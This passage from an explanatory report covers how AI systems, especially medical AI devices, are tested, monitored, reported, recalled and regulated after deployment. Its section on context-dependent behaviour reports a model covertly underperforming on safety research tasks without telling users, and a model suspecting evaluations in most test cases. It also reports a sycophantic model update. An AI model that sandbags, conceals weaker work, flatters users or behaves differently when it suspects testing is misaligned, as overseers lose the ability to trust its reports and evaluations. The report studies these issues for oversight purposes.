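An agent can pass an automated test consistently and still produce work that people would reject. METR (2026) studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real faults in open-source software and automated tests check the repairs. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written repairs in three of the benchmark's projects. The models dated from mid-2024 to mid- or late 2025.

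The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed the AI results as a share of that 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that had passed the tests. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected repairs broke other code or did not fully solve the problem, while others did not meet the project's quality standards.

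Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer are different metrics, so the 24-point difference is not strictly a performance gap. However, a buyer may mistake the test pass rate for a forecast of how often maintainers will accept the code. The comparison also put the models at some disadvantage, because the agents could not revise rejected changes in response to reviewers, as human programmers can. Newer models may write more acceptable code, so the figure should not be applied to them. A software team can find its own figure by having maintainers review a random sample of repairs that passed the tests.

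### Changes made by the provider

Companies that build on someone else's model also face the problem that the provider can change it after they have tested their product. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's usual tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it released the update because the other results were good. It believed that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened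 the restraint on sycophancy. People often approve of flattery, so a trial that measured whether users liked the answers was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely.

Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025, although Anthropic had not intentionally changed its models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the company's servers. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of that model's requests, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems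 while others had none. The other two faults corrupted Claude's choice of words and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, spot checks and trials on small groups of users, but it said these missed the decline partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different machines. The company then developed more sensitive tests and ran them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

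Much of the difficulty comes from averaging, because a fault that affects few requests barely changes the overall score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly but only 40% when requests are misdirected. (Both figures are invented.) If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall score falls by only 0.32 points. By the formula for comparing two rates in a trial, detecting that fall would take roughly 250,000 questions in each run, though fewer if both runs used the same questions. If 16% are misdirected, the score falls by 6.4 points, and about 680 questions per run are enough. Innolitics has proposed that device companies rerun their tests every night to catch unannounced changes. Nightly tests would detect a large, lasting fault but could miss one that affects few requests or lasts only an hour.

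A customer can sometimes ask the provider to keep a fixed version available, which would protect against an update like OpenAI's but not a server fault like Anthropic's. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking how device companies should detect changes to models they don't control. The agency also suggests that model developers voluntarily give it a confidential file on each model. Device companies could cite this file in their applications, and according to Innolitics, it could include a commitment to give notice of updates. That commitment would be more useful if it were also in buyers' contracts, since the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose anything.

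### Behaviour that depends on the context

All the methods described so far assume that a model performs a task the same way in a test as in use. Two results from late 2026 are evidence against this assumption.

OpenAI's staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles in some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. The model did not tell users that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The drop was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed about the tasks, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thinks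 the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks.

A laboratory that had measured the model on the second set of tasks and then used it for safety research would have got six points less than it expected, a shortfall of more than a third. A change in the difficulty of the work would not explain this. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no gap, so the behaviour is not inevitable, but evidence from one version can't rule it out in the next. The matched design is also a practical way to check other products. For example, a hospital could present the same case as an exam question and as a routine request, then compare the answers.

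The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The model may have considered this possibility without believing it, and even believing it would not prove that the model acted differently. But a model that behaves well in such a test may behave well in general, or only when a situation looks like a test.

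The rule of three gives a sense of how much evidence could be lost. If a model behaves safely in all 1,000 test cases, and those cases represent real use, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But if its written reasoning includes the possibility that it is under test in 960 of them, only the other 40 bear directly on how it behaves when that possibility has no influence. The upper limit from those 40 alone is about 7%. Even that assumes the 40 are typical, and that the possibility appears in the written reasoning whenever it has an influence. The true failure rate may still be below 0.3%, but the test is much weaker evidence that it is low.

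Developers can make their tests more realistic, but they must then show that the model no longer treats them as tests. Real requests provide better evidence because nobody wrote them for an evaluation. Silent trials and reviews of randomly chosen outputs from ordinary use both rely on such requests. For an agent, however, a silent trial is realistic only up to the first action. If the agent tries to cancel a prescription and the hospital blocks the command, every later step is simulated. The hospital can observe those steps properly only in real use, where a person would need to approve any action that staff could not undo.

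## Who must monitor, report and withdraw a failing system

If a laboratory changes how it reports a blood test and the clot program from the earlier example starts missing more clots, an emergency doctor may be the first to suspect a problem. The hospital can switch the alerts off, but usually only the maker can change the software, and a regulator may have to approve the change. The law requires only some of these steps. In the United States, the largest gap is in monitoring, because makers must report serious harm they learn about, but most don't have to submit a plan for measuring how well their products perform.

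### Noticing the failure

Unlike a broken pump, a program that misses clots looks the same to its user as one that works. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 gives two reasons why users may not notice that an AI device has got worse. The device may be part of a highly automated process that people seldom look at, or it may predict something that a different clinician later confirms. In the second case, an emergency doctor who sends a patient home after a low risk score may never hear that another hospital found the clot.

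The draft therefore recommends that makers monitor performance themselves. Their plan would describe how they will collect and analyse data to detect changes in performance, and how they will watch for likely causes, such as a different mix of patients, corrupted inputs or changes in users' behaviour. It would also explain how they will install fixes promptly and tell users what they find.

This guidance is still a draft. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, the agency moved it to the top-priority list for the following 12 months. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two large device makers' trade associations called the draft at least partly redundant with existing guidance.

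A final version of the guidance may change less than its supporters hope. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft says the agency generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, which relies on substantial equivalence to an existing device, unless it has already made monitoring a condition for that type of device. It can do this when it authorises a new type of device, and it can make a plan a condition of approval for the riskiest devices. But most AI devices came through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so most belong to the group that generally does not need a plan.

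In September 2025 the FDA asked makers, hospitals and others how they monitor devices, including what prompts them to investigate and how they combine expert review with automated checks. It wanted methods already in use at scale and said it was not proposing new policy. In its reply, AMIA (2025), the US association of medical informatics professionals, recommended committees of clinicians and technical staff in each institution, triggers for retesting a device, and pooled performance reports from many institutions. These proposals are sensible, but AMIA sets no thresholds and does not say who should pay.

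European law goes further by requiring providers to look for problems. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime. A hospital that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Act sets no threshold for an acceptable drop in performance.

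The Act's original text set these duties to start on August 2, 2026 for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, and on August 2, 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On either timetable, the monitoring duty does not yet cover AI in medical devices, whose makers already have a similar duty under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021.

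Great Britain's own rules, introduced on June 16, 2025, require makers of medical devices, including software, to keep a surveillance plan, review the data they collect and report worrying trends as well as single incidents. The country's device regulator, the MHRA, also set up a national commission on AI in health care, with a call for evidence that covered how companies, hospitals and clinicians should share responsibility. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026, and that this could benefit patients and developers only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring.

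### Reporting it

The duties are clearer once a maker or hospital learns of serious harm. The periods in the table start when it becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports, and what | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US maker: a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US hospital: a death | FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
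| US hospital: a serious injury | The maker | 10 working days |
| EU or British maker: a serious incident | National regulator | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and public health threats |

US hospitals can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and all reporting by individual doctors and patients is voluntary. The EU AI Act sets its own 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents, but for medical devices the limit applies only to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law covers the rest.

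These duties apply only to products that the law treats as devices. Congress has excluded some software that gives clinicians recommendations, provided they can review the basis for each one. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that in early 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents without notice and exempted more decision support tools and wellness features. A hospital that finds the same kind of error in an exempt product may have no legal duty to report it to anyone.

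Incident reports are also better for detecting broken equipment than for detecting a drop in statistical performance. A program with a sensitivity of 80% will miss 10 of 50 patients with clots, and 20 if its sensitivity falls to 60%. A report of a single missed clot looks the same in both cases, because it omits how many patients the program screened and how many clots it found. A regulator could not calculate the sensitivity even with accurate reports of all 20 missed clots.

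In practice the reports contain even less. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, but 148, about a third, did not contain enough information to tell. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports for the 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for most of the reports, so many devices had none. That could mean the devices worked well, few hospitals used them or nobody noticed their errors. The researchers also argue that the FDA's reporting system was built for malfunctions and has no good way to record drift, or a mismatch between a device's training data and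 its patients.

A better report on a missed clot would include the program's log entry for that patient, the number of patients the program had screened since the last review, and the number of confirmed clots it had flagged.

### Switching it off

A hospital can usually stop using a program at any time, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis alerts, but often nobody has decided in advance who may give the order. Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical products, raised this problem at a conference in November 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: overriding one output, suspending the device across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A doctor at the bedside should be able to override an output immediately. The other two decisions need a named person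 who is available at night, and staff need to know how they will work without the device.

When to suspend a system depends on what would happen without it. If the clot program's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, it still flags 30 of every 50 patients with clots. Switching it off would be a mistake if doctors alone would suspect only 20 of the 50, unless the false alerts did more harm than finding the extra cases did good. Switching it off would be right if doctors had come to rely on the program and were sending home patients they would once have scanned. A hospital that did not measure its own performance before introducing the program will have trouble telling which situation it is in.

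When the duties in the EU's AI Act apply, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk must suspend it and tell the provider and the regulator. A provider that finds its system does not comply with the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

In the United States, a device's maker normally starts a recall voluntarily. A recall can mean repairing a device where it is used as well as removing it, so a software update can count as one. If the maker acts to reduce a risk to health, it must tell the FDA within ten working days. The FDA can order a recall when a device is likely to cause death or serious harm, but it rarely needs to.

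Branden Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6%) in 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation, and most involved devices with little or no clinical validation.

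These figures suggest that testing before release misses faults that early users find quickly. They are weaker evidence that clinical validation would have prevented the recalls, because many devices that were never recalled had no clinical validation either. The share of early recalls is also somewhat inflated, because a device authorised in early 2024 could have had only an early recall by the time the study ended. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investor pressure to launch early may be one reason, but these companies probably also have more customers who could notice a fault, so other devices may have escaped recall because fewer people checked them.

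### Approving the repair

Before 2022, makers often had to send the FDA a new submission to retrain a device's model. Congress then allowed them to agree on changes with the FDA in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the final guidance on these plans for AI devices to August 18, 2025. This guidance is separate from the unfinished draft on monitoring.

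The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides such a plan into three parts: a description of the changes the maker intends to make, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without asking again. Healthcare Dive notes that every change must stay within the device's intended use. For example, a maker could use a plan to improve a retinal screening program on its existing camera, but not to start offering it for glaucoma.

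StarFish Medical, a medical device design company, describes an example from the guidance in which intensive care software raises an alarm when vital signs suggest a patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model on new data to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of its previous value.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the old model's sensitivity was 90% and the margin is two percentage points. If the retrained model detects 900 of 1,000 unstable episodes, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 88.1% to 91.9%, which is entirely above 88%, so the maker can release the update. If it detects 450 of 500, its measured sensitivity is also 90%, but the interval starts at 87.4% and the update fails the test. The maker therefore needs many labelled cases for every update, and hospitals hold most of them. The cases must also be labelled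 carefully, because earlier alarms may have prevented some of the episodes.

Change plans are voluntary and work best for problems the maker foresaw. The clot program's maker could have planned for a gradual change in the mix of patients, but might not have expected a laboratory to change its units. StarFish explains that a change is presumed to need a new submission if the plan does not describe it. The FDA's monitoring draft notes that some corrective actions need no submission, so a simple fix to the data feed might go ahead at once. The hospital may have to wait for anything larger. Meanwhile, it can move the cut-off, restrict the program to patients for whom it still works, or switch it off.

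### How much hospitals check

Because makers have few duties, much of the monitoring in the United States depends on hospitals. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their electronic records supplier. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run such checks.

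The figures were higher in a federal survey of hospitals for 2024, where about 82% of those using predictive AI said they checked its accuracy and 74% said they checked it for bias. Hospitals may be improving, although a change in the questions could explain some of the rise. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and a hospital could answer yes whether it had once compared 50 predictions with outcomes or kept a control chart for every model. Neither survey measured whether the checks found anything or led anyone to change a model.

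The FDA has contracted ECRI to develop a more consistent way of evaluating how AI devices perform over time in clinical use. Schabacker announced the contract on November 18, 2026, and said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part. According to Health Data Management, he gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. ECRI has also expanded its existing network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

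ECRI could use a cluster of incident reports to choose which device to measure, and its measurements would supply the number of patients screened, which the reports lack. But a framework that relies on volunteers will mostly attract hospitals that already monitor well. If 40 large university hospitals take part, the results could look reassuring while the same devices fail in small hospitals that have no staff to spare for the project.

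### What practitioners told NIST

The US standards agency has made the broadest attempt to find out why organisations monitor so little. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held separate workshops in April and May 2025 for 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of an AI consortium. Two reviewers sorted participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme. The report covers AI in general, with particular attention to generative systems, and divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to the clot program.

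| Category | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Sensitivity and PPV each month |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hours when the program was down |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | Share of correct alerts that doctors dismiss |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Attempts to tamper with the inputs |
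| Compliance | Does it follow laws and standards? | Serious injuries reported on time |
| Large-scale impacts | What wider effects does it have on people? | Extra radiation from scans across a region |

Human factors made up a larger share of participants' comments than of the papers' content, which suggests that researchers have neglected these factors. The Thai clinics and the British chatbot study support this interpretation.

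The most basic barrier participants described was a lack of trusted methods and tools. They had no agreed standards to monitor against and did not know which commercial monitoring products had been tested. The right metrics depend on how a system is used, so a company cannot easily build one tool for all its customers. Some participants were also unsure what to do after an alarm.

Information often does not reach the people who could use it. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and customers cannot see how the model works. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and its privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. No central body collects reports of flaws in AI systems generally, and participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

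Incentives make this worse. Customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring, and a company that publishes its incidents can look worse than a competitor that doesn't. Internal procedures can discourage even willing staff. One participant described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

The remaining obstacles to monitoring are cost and staffing. Expert reviewers are expensive, organisations have trouble hiring people who understand AI, and long tasks done by agents take more computing power and time to check. A hospital without AI experts may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident in the results.

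The NIST study is a useful list of problems, but it cannot be used to rank them. Two workshops were by invitation, the organisers took notes instead of recordings, and the number of comments on each subject depended on who attended. Nobody measured how much monitoring costs or how many failures it catches. The study also leaves open who should monitor a system and who should repair it when monitoring finds a fault.

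### Who should pay, and who should be liable?

The maker knows how it built the model, can change the software and supplies many hospitals, so it could notice a fault that affects all of them. But it usually does not know what happened to the patients. The hospital has the outcomes, chooses the cut-off and controls the data feeds and the staff's work, but it often cannot inspect or repair the model. In replies to the FDA, health care providers wanted makers to be responsible, while device companies preferred the existing rules.

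The staff time required is by itself a strong argument against making hospitals do everything. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same X-ray program and each reviews 385 cases a month, at three minutes a case. Together they would spend about 9,600 hours a month. If each reviewed only ten cases and they pooled the results, the work would take 250 hours a month. With an error rate of 10%, the margin of error on the program's overall error rate would still be less than one percentage point.

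However, pooling can miss a problem at a single hospital, because ten cases a month are too few to reveal it. If the program's error rate at one hospital rose to 30%, reviewers there would find about three errors in a typical month, but reviewers at about 35 of the other hospitals would also find about three by chance. A maker, or a body such as ECRI, can easily monitor problems common to all the hospitals, but each hospital still has to watch for problems of its own, such as those caused by a new scanner, a changed laboratory unit or a ward that ignores alerts.

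Leaving the work to makers also creates a conflict of interest. A maker's reporting deadlines start when it becomes aware of harm, so a company that measures its product closely will find more to report, and more evidence that patients' lawyers could use, than a company that looks less. A duty to measure would remove the advantage of looking less and help prevent careless companies from undercutting careful ones, though it would be a heavier burden for a small company with few customers.

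Liability could push makers in the same direction, but it works poorly for failures that show up only in statistics. In the United States, the Supreme Court has largely shielded makers of the riskiest devices from state lawsuits if the FDA approved the device through its fullest review, but not makers that used the 510(k) route, as most makers of AI devices do. Patients can therefore sue the makers of most AI devices, but they have to prove that a fault more likely than not caused their injury. When the clot program's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, it misses 20 of 50 clots instead of ten. If the 20 include the ten it would have missed anyway, each patient has only an even chance of having been harmed by the fault, which falls just short of the standard of proof. All 20 could lose their cases, even though the fault harmed ten of them.

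The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a safety update. If a company does not disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, a court can presume that its product was defective, which gives makers a reason to keep good records. The directive does not settle what a hospital owes a patient after ignoring a warning or using a program on people it was not meant for.

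The dispute is different for models that hospitals build themselves, because the maker and the user are the same organisation. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices, and that three experts supported the plan. Such a hospital has access to both the model and its patients' outcomes, so it has less excuse for not monitoring, but nobody outside the hospital has a commercial reason to check its work.

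In the FDA's 2026 funding law, Congress gave the agency 90 days to assess whether it has enough authority to oversee the performance of AI devices in use and to identify any changes it needs, according to the Congressional Research Service. Others think existing powers are enough, and the FDA has considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from review before release. Those devices would still be subject to incident reporting, but as the missed clots show, incident reports cannot reveal a fall in sensitivity. Unless makers were required to measure performance, the exemption would therefore remove a check without replacing it.

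For commercial products, the most reasonable arrangement is for the maker to pay for routine measurement, hospitals to supply the outcomes, and an independent body to do the calculations where the stakes are high. Hospitals should remain responsible for their own data feeds, cut-offs and staff. A hospital can arrange much of this without legislation, through a purchase contract that specifies the metric and its lowest acceptable value, requires notice of every software change, and specifies who pays for an investigation when performance falls below that value. Large hospital networks can insist on such terms, but a small hospital buying the same product usually has to accept the maker's terms. That is the best argument for putting the duty in law.
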